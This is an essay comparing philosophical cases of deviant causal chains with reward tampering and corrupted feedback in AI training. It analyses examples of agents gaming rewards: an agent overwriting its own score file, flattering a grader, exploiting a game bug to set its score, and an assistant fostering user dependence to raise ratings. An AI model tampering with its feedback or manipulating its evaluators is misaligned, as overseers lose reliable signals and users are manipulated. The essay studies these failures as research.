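# Deviant causal chains and corrupted feedback

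## Two problems about causing something in the right way

A deviant causal chain is a sequence of causes through which a person's desire leads to the result they wanted, without their bringing it about intentionally. The standard example, from 1973, appears in the philosopher Donald Davidson's collected papers, *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire caused the result he wanted, but he did not drop the man intentionally.

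Something similar can happen when a developer trains an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks and changes in response to feedback) on the marks its work receives. Suppose the agent finds a way to write its own marks into the file where they are recorded, and the marks go up. The developer set up the training to get high marks, but the agent ought not to learn from these marks.

In both cases the hoped-for result occurs, and the problem is how it came about. Philosophers have tried since the 1960s to say what it takes for a human action to bring about a result in the right way, and AI safety researchers face a version of this question when they try to say which feedback is corrupt. The two literatures have developed largely apart, so applying a lesson from one to the other is an inference that may fail where the problems differ. One difference is that the climber case is about whether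 he acted intentionally, while the case of the marks is about whether the feedback is legitimate, meaning that the agent ought to learn from it. An agent can cause an illegitimate mark without intending anything.

### Why Davidson made reasons into causes

The climber example is a problem for the causal theory of action, the view that behaviour is intentional action when the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry describes this as possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action, though it has challengers.

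When Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many of his contemporaries thought that reasons could not be causes at all, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the dispute. A. I. Melden, for example, argued from the premise that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect. Wanting to signal a turn does not seem logically distinct from signalling, because a driver with no wish to signal would not count as intentionally signalling. Davidson answered that logical connections depend on how we describe events, whereas causal connections hold between the events themselves. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the word "sunburn" already mentions the sun, but the sun still causes the burn.

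Davidson's own account starts with what he calls a primary reason, which combines a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind with a belief that the action in question is of that kind. The pro attitude may be a desire, a moral view or a passing urge. Together, the attitude and belief rationalise the action by letting an observer see what counted in its favour from the agent's point of view, but they do so only under some descriptions of the action. For example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler to his presence. For Davidson this is a single action with several descriptions. The man's desire for light makes sense of it as turning on the light but not as alerting a prowler, so he turned on the light intentionally and alerted the prowler unintentionally.

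Davidson then added the condition that the primary reason must cause the action, because a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus has some. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make the trip reasonable, so the content of his desires and beliefs doesn't determine which reason he acted on. If Larry went for the haircut, then on Davidson's view that is because the desire for a haircut and its matching belief caused him to go, and the desire for cream soda did not.

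Davidson makes a related point. Someone poisoning Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive caused the act. This mistake is possible only if there is a fact about which motive caused it, and a list of the person's motives does not include that fact.

Some of Davidson's opponents held that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a wider pattern. In Melden's example, a driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal and how to do it, and he raises his arm. They said that this setting makes the raised arm a signal. Davidson replied that this leaves out why the driver raised it. A driver could approach the same turn, know the same things, and raise his arm to wave to a friend.

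Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, takes the core of the argument to be that there is no real alternative to reading "because" causally, so its strength depends on how weak the alternatives are. Rival accounts have since appeared. One group appeals to counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened had things been different. On this view, Mary eats asparagus for her health and not for the taste if she would have eaten it even if it weren't delicious, but wouldn't have eaten it if it weren't healthy. Proponents say that Mary's purposes make such claims true, with no need for a causal link. A causal theorist will ask what it is for a purpose to make a claim true without causing anything. That question remains open, but any rival account must still meet Davidson's challenge of distinguishing the reason someone acted on from the reasons they merely had.

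Even if Davidson is right, he has given only a necessary condition, as he said in a footnote to the reprinted essay. Speaks states it as a one-way conditional. If someone does a thing intentionally, then for some feature F, the person favours actions with F, believes that this action has F, and does it because of that attitude and belief. The climber shows that the converse is false. He favours whatever would rid him of the weight and believes that loosening his hold would do so, and this desire and belief cause him to loosen it, but he does not loosen it intentionally. To turn the conditional into a definition, one has to add "in the right way" to the causal clause and explain what that phrase means.

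Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, describes such cases as seeming to satisfy the theory's conditions while clashing with our ordinary judgement that the person did not act intentionally. Non-philosophers tend to share this judgement. Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, gave 201 people one of two stories in which Alice is driving to a gun shop because she means to kill Bob, and Bob steps into the road. In one story Alice recognises him and accelerates. In the other she does not recognise him, brakes too late and kills him. Asked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether Alice intentionally killed Bob, people averaged 6.78 when she recognised him and 2.76 when she did not. Answers to the accident story were much more spread out, so agreement was not unanimous. People also rated Alice's desire as less of a cause in the accident (3.48 against 6.17),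 which suggests that some of them doubted that the desire caused the death at all, though philosophers usually grant that it did.

### How a score reaches a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that behaviour that brought high rewards becomes more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) explains that the reward may come from a human supervisor or from a program that assesses the agent's performance. Reward is one form of feedback. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses "feedback" for any information that guides learning, such as a demonstration of how to do the task.

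The evaluator is the person or system whose judgement of the agent's work should produce the feedback. The designer is whoever set up the feedback process and intends it to work in a certain way. (Kumar and colleagues split this role between someone who defines the task and someone who chooses what the agent learns from, but a single designer is enough for most purposes.) The feedback channel is the series of steps that leads from the agent's work to a change in the agent. The evaluator observes and judges the work, something records the judgement, and an update alters the agent.

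Standard models of reinforcement learning assume that the agent always receives the reward it should, so they leave out the channel. In practice the channel consists of people, files and machinery that the agent's actions can affect. Kumar and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built a simulator with such a channel. Two blocks store the current reward as the difference between their positions along one axis. A feedback provider writes each new reward by moving one block, and the agent learns from whatever difference it then reads. But the agent can push the blocks too. If it pushes the block that the provider moves, the reading is wrong until the provider writes the next reward. If it pushes the other block, the base, later readings are wrong as well, because the provider keeps placing its block relative to the base's original position. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled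 Approval* (2020) frames the general problem as how a user can reliably communicate a task when the agent could, in principle, tamper with any piece of information.

An agent cannot detect the fault from its rewards alone, as Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Let ṙ be the true reward in a situation s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent observes r̂ = C_s(ṙ), where C_s is the "corruption function" for that situation. Usually C_s leaves the reward unchanged. When a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, C_s turns every true reward into a 1.

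For any such world, we can imagine a mirror world in which the true reward is 1 − ṙ and the corruption function undoes the reversal before the agent sees anything. The agent observes the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way, and the more true reward it collects in one, the less it collects in the other. So if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any learning method will, in its worst world, fall short of the best achievable result by at least half as much as the worst method would. The robot cannot work out from its rewards whether the shower is a fault and baking cakes is good, or the reverse. Somebody has to supply knowledge about the channel from outside, and that requires some idea of which routes to a score are acceptable.

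An agent can receive a high reward for poor work without any interference. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. The scoring worked as designed, but it rewarded something other than what its makers wanted, which is usually called a misspecified reward. In 2017 Everitt and colleagues grouped this case with broken sensors and hijacked channels as corrupt reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a narrower category, reward tampering, which it defines as an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. It excludes the "gaming" of a badly written rule.

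A small grid world in the 2021 paper contains both faults. The designer wants the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the reward rule at first wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the rule changes to the intended one. Two other squares, one for rocks and one for diamonds, flip the corresponding reward between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on them. An agent that maximises the reward it observes will set both rewards to +1 and then collect both rocks and diamonds. The original reward for rocks is misspecified, and flipping the rewards is tampering. Everitt and colleagues also count it as tampering if the agent walks around the user to avoid the correction, so an agent can tamper without altering the reward rule.

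Their definition depends heavily on the word "inappropriate". Kumar and colleagues admit that tampering is "tricky to define precisely, despite clear intuitions in specific cases". Philosophers of action have a similar problem with the climber. They have responded by collecting cases and testing each proposed definition on them, and the same method suits feedback.

### Eight grading cases

Imagine that an evaluator, Mara, grades an agent's reports from 0 to 10. Software files her score, and a training process uses the filed score to update the agent. A report is worth the score it merits by the standards the designer wants Mara to apply.

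1. Ordinary grade. The report is worth 9, and Mara gives it a 9.
2. Overwritten score. The report is worth 3, and the agent files a 9.
3. True overwrite. The report is worth 9, and the agent files the 9 itself.
4. Replaced channel. The line that carries Mara's scores fails, and an engineer routes them another way.
5. Slip. The report so startles Mara that her finger hits 9, which is the score she would have chosen.
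6. Flattered grader. The agent praises Mara, and the praise turns a 6 into a 9.
7. Persuaded grader. The agent shows Mara a real merit that she had missed, and her 6 becomes a 9.
8. Accidental fault. The agent does its ordinary work, which happens to trigger a bug, and the bug files a 9.

These cases are invented and no survey has collected people's verdicts on them, but some verdicts are easy to predict. Nearly everyone will accept the ordinary grade as legitimate feedback and reject the overwritten score. The replaced channel should also raise few objections, because the scores sent over the new line are still Mara's scores for the reports she read, even though nobody planned for that line. A strict reader might want the designer to approve the repair first.

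Most readers will also agree that the agent ought not to learn from the 9 in the accidental fault. They may disagree about whether the agent tampered with anything. Its work influenced the reward process, but it only did its job, so it seems more natural to say that the feedback is corrupt but the agent didn't tamper with it. This becomes harder to maintain if the 9 reinforces whatever set off the bug and the agent starts doing it repeatedly.

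People will probably disagree about the true overwrite. In its favour, the file holds the number that an honest process would have put there, so the observed reward equals the true one. Against it, Mara's judgement played no part in producing the 9, and nothing in the case ties the 9 to the report's quality, so the agent could have filed the same number for a bad report. In practice, the update may also strengthen the habit of filing scores along with the habit of writing good reports. The case partly resembles Larry's trip to the barber, although the comparison is an inference. Larry had one reason to go but went for another. Similarly, the report's merit is a good reason for a 9 but may not be why the file contains one.

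Mara's slip is closer to the climber's case. Here the report does cause the 9, by surprising Mara, much as the climber's desire loosens his grip by unnerving him. A rule that required only that the number be correct and that the report cause it would accept her 9. Readers who care mainly about the number will see no harm in that. Others will say that feedback ought to express a judgement, that Mara had not yet made one, and that a shockingly bad report might have made her hit the same key.

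In the flattered grader and persuaded grader cases, the agent's words change Mara's mind and she enters the 9 herself. Most readers will reject the flattery and accept the persuasion, because praise of Mara has no bearing on the report and the persuasion points out one of the report's merits. But someone could argue that the flattery case is a misspecified reward and not tampering, because the designer asked for Mara's opinion, which is now a 9, and chose a grader with a weakness for praise. Someone else could distrust even the persuasion, because an agent trained on Mara's scores will learn to point out merits and pass over faults. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games, so that the user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up. The user may give those ratings sincerely, yet might have objected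 at the outset to how the assistant obtained them.

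## The classic cases and where a chain can go wrong

Philosophers have tested the causal theory mainly on three stories: a nephew who runs over his uncle, a gunman whose missed shot stampedes wild pigs, and Davidson's climber. In each, a desire and a belief seem to make sense of a deed, they cause the person's body to move, and the movement produces the result the person wanted. The theory sets no further conditions, yet most people would say the person did not produce the result intentionally.

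### The nephew, the pigs and the climber

Mele (1987), in *Intentional Action and Wayward Causal Chains*, traces the problem of deviant causal chains to a paper that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1964. Chisholm's example of the nephew followed in 1966. As *Deviant causal chains and causal processes* (2005) retells it, a man wants to kill his uncle to inherit a fortune. While he is driving, the desire agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and hits and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. His desire caused his body to move, and the movement killed the man he wanted dead. But he had not set out to hit anyone and did not know whom he was hitting, so it would be odd to say that he killed his uncle intentionally.

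The nephew probably does not meet every condition of Davidson's version of the theory. As Speaks states it, the person must believe that the particular action he performs has the feature he favours, and the nephew does not believe this about running over the pedestrian. A defender of Davidson could say that the theory already handles the case correctly. The case is a counterexample only on a looser reading, on which it is enough for the nephew to believe that killing his uncle would bring him the money.

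Davidson's *Freedom to Act* (1973) describes a case, credited to Daniel Bennett, in which a man shoots at someone he means to kill and misses widely, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman wanted the man dead and believed that pulling the trigger would kill him. This desire and belief caused him to pull the trigger, and pulling it did kill the man, so his belief was true. But the way the death came about had nothing to do with how the gunman expected it to happen. As Keil puts it, "He wanted the victim's death, but he did not want this death." Davidson wrote only that the pigs throw doubt on whether the killing was intentional, which is more cautious than the verdict usually attached to the case. Pears, in *The Appropiate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions*, has a less outlandish variant in which the bullet misses and the noise of the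 gun gives the victim a fatal heart attack.

The climber also meets the conditions in full, yet he never chose to loosen his hold. Davidson argued that it wouldn't be enough to require that the desire and belief cause him to want to loosen his hold, and that this want then cause the loosening. We would still have to ask how the want caused the movement, since it might have done so by unnerving him. According to Keil, replacing desires with intentions doesn't help either, because the climber could intend to let go immediately and lose control of his hands a moment later.

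Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, traces our verdicts on the climber and the gunman to a lack of control. The climber has lost his grip, and the gunman cannot steer the herd of wild pigs. This diagnosis seems right for the climber but less complete for the gunman, because a marksman who hits his target kills intentionally even though he cannot steer the bullet after firing. The difference between the marksman and the gunman therefore can't be that the marksman controls every stage of the chain.

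### Basic and nonbasic deviance

The gunman and the climber differ in where their chains go wrong. A basic action is, roughly, something a person does directly and not by doing something else, such as crooking a finger. In basic deviance, the fault lies between the person's mental state and the basic action, so that the person performs no action at all. In nonbasic deviance, the fault lies between the basic action and its further effects, so that the person does something intentionally, but not the thing in question. (Other writers call these antecedential and consequential waywardness, or primary and secondary deviance, with slightly different boundaries.)

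Davidson's criterion for action can be used to tell basic from nonbasic deviance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that an action is something an agent does that is intentional under some description. The gunman did not intentionally stampede the pigs, but he intentionally pulled the trigger and shot at the man, so the deviance in his case is nonbasic. The climber's loosening grip is not intentional under any description, so the deviance in his case is basic.

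The nephew is harder to classify because writers tell his story differently. Keil describes him as a reckless driver and groups him with the gunman, as someone who clearly acts. In *Deviant causal chains and causal processes*, the nephew loses control of the car before he hits anyone, which makes him more like the climber, although he was driving intentionally until then.

Davidson contrasted "external" chains like the gunman's with "internal" ones like the climber's, which suggests that the skin is the boundary between them. Keil quotes a counterexample from Ralf Stoecker. A man feels sick and tries to cure himself with an injection. The substance is useless, but he handles the needle so clumsily that the pain makes him vomit, which settles his stomach. The chain goes astray inside his body, but the case is of the same type as the gunman's, because he intentionally gave himself an injection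 and it cured him in a way he had not foreseen.

The boundary can also shift outwards. Pears discusses an experienced typist who types the letter S without knowing which finger he uses. He doesn't seem to move that finger intentionally, at least under that description, so one might say that typing the letter is his basic action, even though it involves a typewriter. When he was learning, he knew which finger he was using, and moving it was the basic action, so what counts as basic depends partly on skill.

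Pears also explains why basic deviance is hard to describe. He calls the part of the chain up to and including the bodily movement "the vestibule of agency". Outside the vestibule, a deviant chain often doesn't match what the person intended. The gunman, for example, meant to stop his enemy's heart with a bullet, not a noise. Inside the vestibule, there is usually no specific intention for the chain to violate, because someone who intends to open his hand has no view about which nerve impulses should open it. At most he has a general intention to send whatever impulses will work, much as someone who buys matches from a vending machine intends the mechanism to work in whatever way delivers the box. If the climber had a general intention of that sort, his panic would satisfy it.

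Philosophers disagree about which type of deviance is the greater threat. Davidson was unsure whether anyone could solve the problem of the pigs but thought the climber's problem insurmountable. Keil thinks the pigs are the harder problem, at least for anyone who hopes that scientists will identify the faulty chains. Physiologists might conceivably find some anomaly between the climber's thoughts and his hand, but they would find none in the gunman, whose brain and trigger finger worked perfectly.

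### A fault before the intention

In 1987 Mele added a case in which both stretches of the chain are in order. Fred is taking a machine-marked multiple-choice test. On the question sheet he circles the letters of the answers he feels sure of, planning to copy them onto the answer sheet later. For question 45 he is confident that the answer is the word "bee", which is printed next to the letter a. His pencil slips and he circles b, which happens to be the correct answer. When he copies his answers, he sees the circled b and fills in the space under b, intending to give the right answer, and he gives it.

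Fred's intention moves his hand in the normal way, and filling in that space is all it takes to answer correctly. The chain goes wrong earlier, when he forms the intention, because he wrongly believes that the circled letter marks the answer he chose. Mele calls this tertiary waywardness and says that Fred no more gives the correct answer intentionally than a student who fills in spaces at random as time runs out.

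One could object that Fred had a richer plan, namely to copy the letter printed beside the answer he favoured. In that case he failed to follow his plan, and no third category is needed. Mele admits that the example would then fail, but says that Fred could just as well have planned simply to fill in the space under b. Adams (1989), in *Tertiary Waywardness Tamed*, accepts this but disputes the diagnosis. On Adams's account, a person acts intentionally only if they receive information about their movements, compare it with their intention, and make corrections. One can break this loop by immobilising the person's arm, blindfolding them so that they cannot tell what they have done, or telling them falsely that they have done what they meant to do. Fred's slip is like the false report, since he took himself to have circled the letter next to "bee". Adams concludes that the false belief matters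 only because it deprives Fred of control. The loop is also broken when someone drops a vase out of nervousness, though that person may have no false beliefs.

This is attractive because it gives one explanation for several kinds of case. Keil objects that it relies on what it ought to explain. Adams requires the loop to stay intact until the agent's part in the action is over, but a causal theorist who is trying to define action in terms of ordinary causes cannot assume the idea of an agent's part in an action.

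### The links of the feedback channel

These philosophers wrote about human action, so extending their distinctions to the training of an AI agent is an inference. How well they apply depends on the part of the feedback channel. In the grading example, the channel has three main links: perceiving the report, scoring it (judging it and entering the score), and recording (a device files the score and updates the agent).

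Action theory applies most directly to entering the score, because this is itself an action that Mara does for a reason. She wants to give the report the score it merits, she believes that this is a 9, and the desire and belief cause her to press the 9 key. All three kinds of deviance can occur here:

- Having settled on a 9, Mara is so nervous about giving such a high mark that her finger jerks onto the 9. This is basic deviance, and it copies the climber's case closely.
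- She presses 9, the program crashes, and on restarting it fills the empty field with a default value, which happens to be 9. This is nonbasic deviance, like the pigs.
- She opens another agent's report by mistake, thinks it worth a 9, and enters a 9 for a report that also happens to merit one. Like Fred, she carries out her intention perfectly but has it only because of a mix-up.

This has limits as a guide to legitimacy. If Mara took a bribe to enter a 9, she would enter it intentionally and without deviance, but the agent still ought not to learn from it. The evaluator may also be a program, as Everitt and colleagues pointed out, and it is not obvious that such a program has reasons. If it has none, the scoring link is not an action, just as the filing is not.

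Reading the report is much closer to seeing than to acting. Mara can decide to open it, but she can't decide what she will find there. For her reading to go well, the report has to cause her impression of it, and the impression has to match the report. Keil suggests that perception is the closest analogy to deviant action, because a scene can cause a hallucination that happens to match it. That case comes from the philosopher David Lewis.

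Judging stands somewhere between reading and entering. Davidson held that coming to have a belief isn't something an agent does, even though beliefs may be partly in our control. If he is right, Mara doesn't act when she comes to think the report is worth a 9, and a fault in her judgement is a fault in how she got her reason for acting, as in Fred's case.

Neither model fits the device. A filing program has no reasons to act on and presumably no experience that could match or fail to match the report. Keil draws a comparison with medicines, whose side effects differ from their main effects only in that nobody wants them. Similarly, a program with a bug follows its code as strictly as a program without one. We can call its output a fault only if we know what the designer wanted the program to do.

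The feedback channel as a whole also runs in the opposite direction from an action. An action runs from mind to world, as when the gunman first forms an intention and then tries to make the world match it. With feedback, the work comes first, and the score should match the work and inform the agent about it. We therefore judge an action's success by what the person intended, and a score's accuracy by what the report merits. Entering the score is itself a mind-to-world step, but it is a small part of a longer process that runs from world to mind.

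Of the accounts in this literature, Adams's loop most closely resembles a feedback channel because it includes the return path. An overwritten score can fairly be described as false news of success fed into training. But a person in Adams's loop compares the news with their own intention and corrects their own movements, whereas in training the designer sets the standard and the correction changes the agent.

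### Where the eight grading cases fall

The cases are spread unevenly over the channel, with half of them at the recording link.

| Case | Link | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grade | None | Every link works as the designer intended |
| Persuaded grader | Perceiving | Mara sees a merit that she had missed |
| Flattered grader | Scoring (judging) | Praise of Mara raises her opinion of the report |
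| Slip | Scoring (entering) | Mara's finger hits 9 before she has chosen a score |
| Replaced channel | Recording | Her scores reach the file by a new line |
| Overwritten score | Recording | The agent files a 9 for a report worth 3 |
| True overwrite | Recording | The agent files a 9 for a report worth 9 |
| Accidental fault | Recording | A bug files a 9 |

Some of these placements are debatable. The persuasion changes Mara's judgement as well as what she notices. Both the persuasion and the flattery also work through a second agent's mind, which raises separate problems.

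Only some of the faulty cases resemble deviant chains. Keil distinguishes three outcomes when something unforeseen interferes with an action. The action may fail, the person may notice the problem and adapt, or the intended result may come about anyway in a way the person did not plan. Only the last is deviance. If the intended result is a score that matches the report's merit, then the overwritten score and the flattered grader are failures, because the number is wrong. So is the accidental fault, unless the report happened to merit its 9. The replaced channel is a case of adapting, although the engineer adapts rather than Mara. In the remaining two cases, the slip and the true overwrite, the number is right but came about in an unplanned way. A theory of deviance could at best explain what is wrong with those two, so a definition of corrupted feedback has to cover more than deviance.

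The slip is also only a loose match for the climber case. The climber already had a desire and a belief that made sense of letting go, whereas Mara has not yet judged the report when her finger moves. She has no belief that the report is worth a 9, so no such belief can have caused the 9, deviantly or otherwise. The nervous Mara, who has already settled on a 9, is a closer parallel. She doesn't enter her score intentionally either, but many people would be more willing to let the agent learn from it because it reflects a judgement she had made. If they are right, feedback can be legitimate even if nobody gave it intentionally.

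Whether the true overwrite is deviant depends on whose intention we consider. Suppose the agent has something like an intention to get a 9 into the file. It writes the 9 by exactly the steps it planned, so relative to that intention the overwrite isn't deviant. The designer also wanted a 9 in the file, because the report merits one, but wanted it to come from Mara's reading of the report. Relative to the designer's intention, the chain is about as deviant as the one that ran through the pigs.

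## The right way as the way that was planned

In both the true overwrite and the pigs case, someone gets the result they wanted by a route they did not intend. People usually intend a way of reaching a result as well as the result, so a natural proposal is that a causal chain is deviant when it departs from the plan.

### Building the route into the intention

In 1968 the philosopher Jerome Shaffer used this idea to answer Chisholm's example of the nephew. According to Keil, Shaffer's condition is that a person who intentionally brings about an end must also intentionally bring about any means it requires. The nephew killed his uncle by hitting him with a car, but he did not hit him intentionally, so under this condition he did not kill him intentionally. Nor did the gunman kill his victim intentionally, because he did not stampede the pigs intentionally.

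The condition helps less with the climber. Opening one's hand is normally a basic action, so there are no means for the condition to apply to. Fred's answer in the multiple-choice test also meets the condition, at least if he planned simply to fill in the space under b, because that is what he did.

Gilbert Harman and John Searle proposed that every intention is partly about how it will be fulfilled. On their view, someone who intends to open a window intends that this very intention will cause them to open it. If they forget the intention and later open the window for some other reason, they have not carried it out. The proposal covers simple bodily movements as well as complicated plans. But if an intention to let go had unnerved the climber, his hand would have opened because of that intention, just as the intention required. To exclude his case, the intention would also have to specify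 how it should cause the movement, and as Pears pointed out, people have no view about that.

Searle therefore added that the intention must remain effective throughout the action. Keil replies that nobody can keep an intention effective once a bullet has left the gun, so the condition would also exclude an ordinary marksman. Searle might mean only that the person must stay in control of what follows, but a causal theorist cannot simply assume control. Keil made the same objection to Adams.

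### What a plan leaves open

Keil's main objection, which applies to any account of this kind, is that hardly anything happens exactly as planned, so departing from the plan cannot be enough to make a chain deviant. In an example from the philosopher Carl Ginet, a footballer shoots hard at the goal, and the ball goes in after the goalkeeper's touch slightly changes its path. The player did not foresee the touch, but he still scored intentionally.

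One could answer that the exact path of the ball was never part of his plan, and that only departures from something in the plan should count. Keil responds that the pigs were not part of the gunman's plan either. He had not noticed them, so he intended neither to use them nor to avoid them. Keil compares a plan to a novel. Flaubert never tells us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, and neither answer would contradict the book. What actually happens has to settle every detail that a plan leaves open, and in the gunman's case those details included the herd of pigs.

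This seems too quick, because the gunman presumably expected a bullet to do the killing. Keil considers a gunman who explicitly planned to kill with a well-aimed shot to the head and had dismissed the pigs as unlikely. Keil agrees that the trampling contradicts this man's plan, but says that the man has therefore failed to do what he intended, and that a chain is deviant only if it fulfils the intention. Some readers will find this reply too convenient, since it excludes just those cases that an appeal to the plan can handle. Still, adding detail to a plan never rules out every deviant chain. For example, a bullet that bounces off a rock and strikes the victim's head would fulfil a plan to kill him with a bullet to the head.

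Making the plan less detailed doesn't help either. Keil describes a woman who wants to die and arranges four methods at once in case some of them fail. All four fail and rescuers find her alive, but she dies of pneumonia three days later. Her precautions suggest that she intended to die no matter how, in which case she achieved what she intended. If she intended to die by one of the four methods, she did not. Keil calls an intention that accepts any route "stoic", and concludes that nobody really has one, because it would blur the difference between what we do and what happens to us.

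One can doubt that conclusion and still accept the objection. Someone who copies a manuscript to four places may well want it to survive no matter how. If all four copies are lost and it survives because a stranger kept one, their wish has come true in full, but they did not save the manuscript intentionally. With a broad enough plan, then, an event can match the plan perfectly and still not be the person's own doing. (Keil's own solution relies on what people can say about their intentions afterwards.)

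### Whose plan counts for feedback

An agent that overwrites its score does exactly what it planned, and so does Mara if she takes a bribe, so both satisfy Shaffer's condition. These chains deviate only from the designer's plan. To apply plan-matching to feedback, we therefore have to compare what happened with the intentions of someone who may have been absent when it happened.

In one respect this makes things easier, because Keil needs to separate deviant chains from failures and we don't need to do so to judge legitimacy. If the designer explicitly planned for Mara to choose every score, the true overwrite contradicts the plan, and calling this deviance or failure makes no difference to the training. A designer can therefore make real progress by writing down more of the plan.

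In another respect the designer's task is harder. The designer has to foresee what might go wrong in a process that may run many thousands of times, rather than with one shot as the gunman did. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so it is likely to find gaps nobody thought about.

In the grading cases, whether a route fits the plan also depends on how the plan is worded. If the designer planned for Mara's scores to travel along a particular line, the replaced channel departs from the plan, although hardly anyone would reject the feedback. If we describe the plan more broadly, as getting Mara's scores into the file, the replaced channel fits. But if we describe it more broadly still, as getting a correct score into the file, the true overwrite fits too. To choose between these descriptions, we already need to know which features of the route matter. And if the plan is only that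 Mara reads the report and gives her opinion, it doesn't distinguish flattery from persuasion, since the designer may have thought about neither.

### Conditions the designer takes for granted

Everitt and colleagues' 2021 definition of tampering is close to a plan-matching account. They assume an intended reward function, which would reward the work the designer wants, and an implemented one, which produces the actual reward. The user assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that certain "intended-RF conditions" (RF for reward function) will hold, and hopes that the implemented function will then eventually match the intended one. The agent tampers with the implemented function if it influences that function by making some of these conditions fail.

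In the formal model, Θ* is the intended reward function and Θₜ is the one in force at time t. In a situation Sₜ, the agent observes the reward R(Sₜ; Θₜ), whereas the intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ*). Both the agent's actions and the user's corrections can affect the next function, Θₜ₊₁. The conditions are a set of permitted situation-action pairs. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, the conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user or step on the squares that flip the rewards.

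An observer therefore cannot identify tampering from the agent's moves and rewards alone. The observer must also know which part of the world counts as the reward function and what the designer assumed about it. This agrees with the point about plans, since the same keystrokes might be tampering in one set-up and an authorised correction in another.

The formal version puts every pair either in the set or outside it. A designer can write the set down for a small grid, but nobody can for a real system, so the word "implicitly" has to cover most of it. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves in the game. An agent could use this bug to set its score directly. A designer who had never heard of the bug would not have thought about those moves, just as the gunman had not thought about the pigs. If we feel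 sure that the designer implicitly ruled them out, our reason seems to be that the result is plainly bad feedback, which is what the definition was supposed to explain.

So the definition inherits Keil's objection, though in a weaker form. A designer can rule out a whole class of routes without foreseeing any of them, for example by requiring that nothing except the game's own scoring rules change the score, which would rule out the Mario bug. The gunman could in principle have intended that nothing except his bullet kill the man, but people seldom form such intentions, whereas designers can do so routinely. The objection still applies where a general prohibition would exclude too much. For example, requiring that nothing except the report influence Mara's score would rule out flattery, but also a conversation in which the agent points out a real merit.

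Everitt and colleagues separately treat the case where an agent corrupts the information that the reward function receives. They define tampering here as changing the relation between the observations and the features that matter for the task "beyond its intended range of variation". It is normally acceptable for a robot to change what its camera shows by turning its head, but not by taping a picture of a diamond over the lens. They specify the features that matter for the task because the covered camera still works in the sense that it shows whatever is in front of it. The limits of the intended range again depend on the designer, who may never have set them.

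None of this mentions what the agent was trying to do. In the accidental fault, the designer assumed that the software would file Mara's score, and the agent's report made this condition fail, so on a literal reading the agent has tampered. Anyone who finds this harsh will want to add a requirement that the agent intended the result.

### What it is for an agent to intend a score

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intent in a way that doesn't require reading an agent's mind. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for it. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. If the money were guaranteed, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the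 car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

In the formal version, an agent follows a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, and tries to maximise its utility U. A "setting" is one way that chance might turn out. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting e if there are a set of variables Y that includes the outcome, a set of settings W that includes e, and an alternative policy π̂ such that

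E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed in W at the values it has under π]

and no smaller choice of Y or W would do. (In full, each variable in Y has its own set of settings.) The requirement that nothing smaller would do keeps side effects and lucky accidents out.

In the example of the overwritten score, suppose the report is worth 3, the agent's utility is the filed score, and in one run out of ten the software is faulty and files a 9 whatever anyone does. If the agent overwrites the score, it always gets 9. If it leaves the file alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.6. If a 9 were guaranteed in the runs without the fault, leaving the file alone would also yield 9, so the inequality holds and the agent intends the 9 in those runs. Adding a guarantee in the faulty runs is unnecessary, so the agent does not intend the 9 there. Ward and colleagues reach the same verdict about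 a recommender system whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The system gets credit for the viewing time but doesn't intend it, because the user would have "watched" whatever the system recommended.

In the accidental fault, the agent's own report sets off the bug. Whether the agent intends the resulting 9 depends on what it believes, because the definition uses the agent's own model of the world. An agent that knows nothing of the bug expects Mara's score to reach the file, so it does not intend to cause the 9. Another agent might know that its wording will trigger the bug and that a different wording would earn a 6 from Mara. If the 9 were guaranteed whichever wording it used, the other wording would be just as good, so this agent intends the 9.

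Both agents may submit the same report, receive the same 9 and undergo the same update. It is hard to see why one should learn from that 9 if the other should not. This is the best reason to think that feedback can be corrupted without intent, even if blame, and perhaps the word "tampering", requires it.

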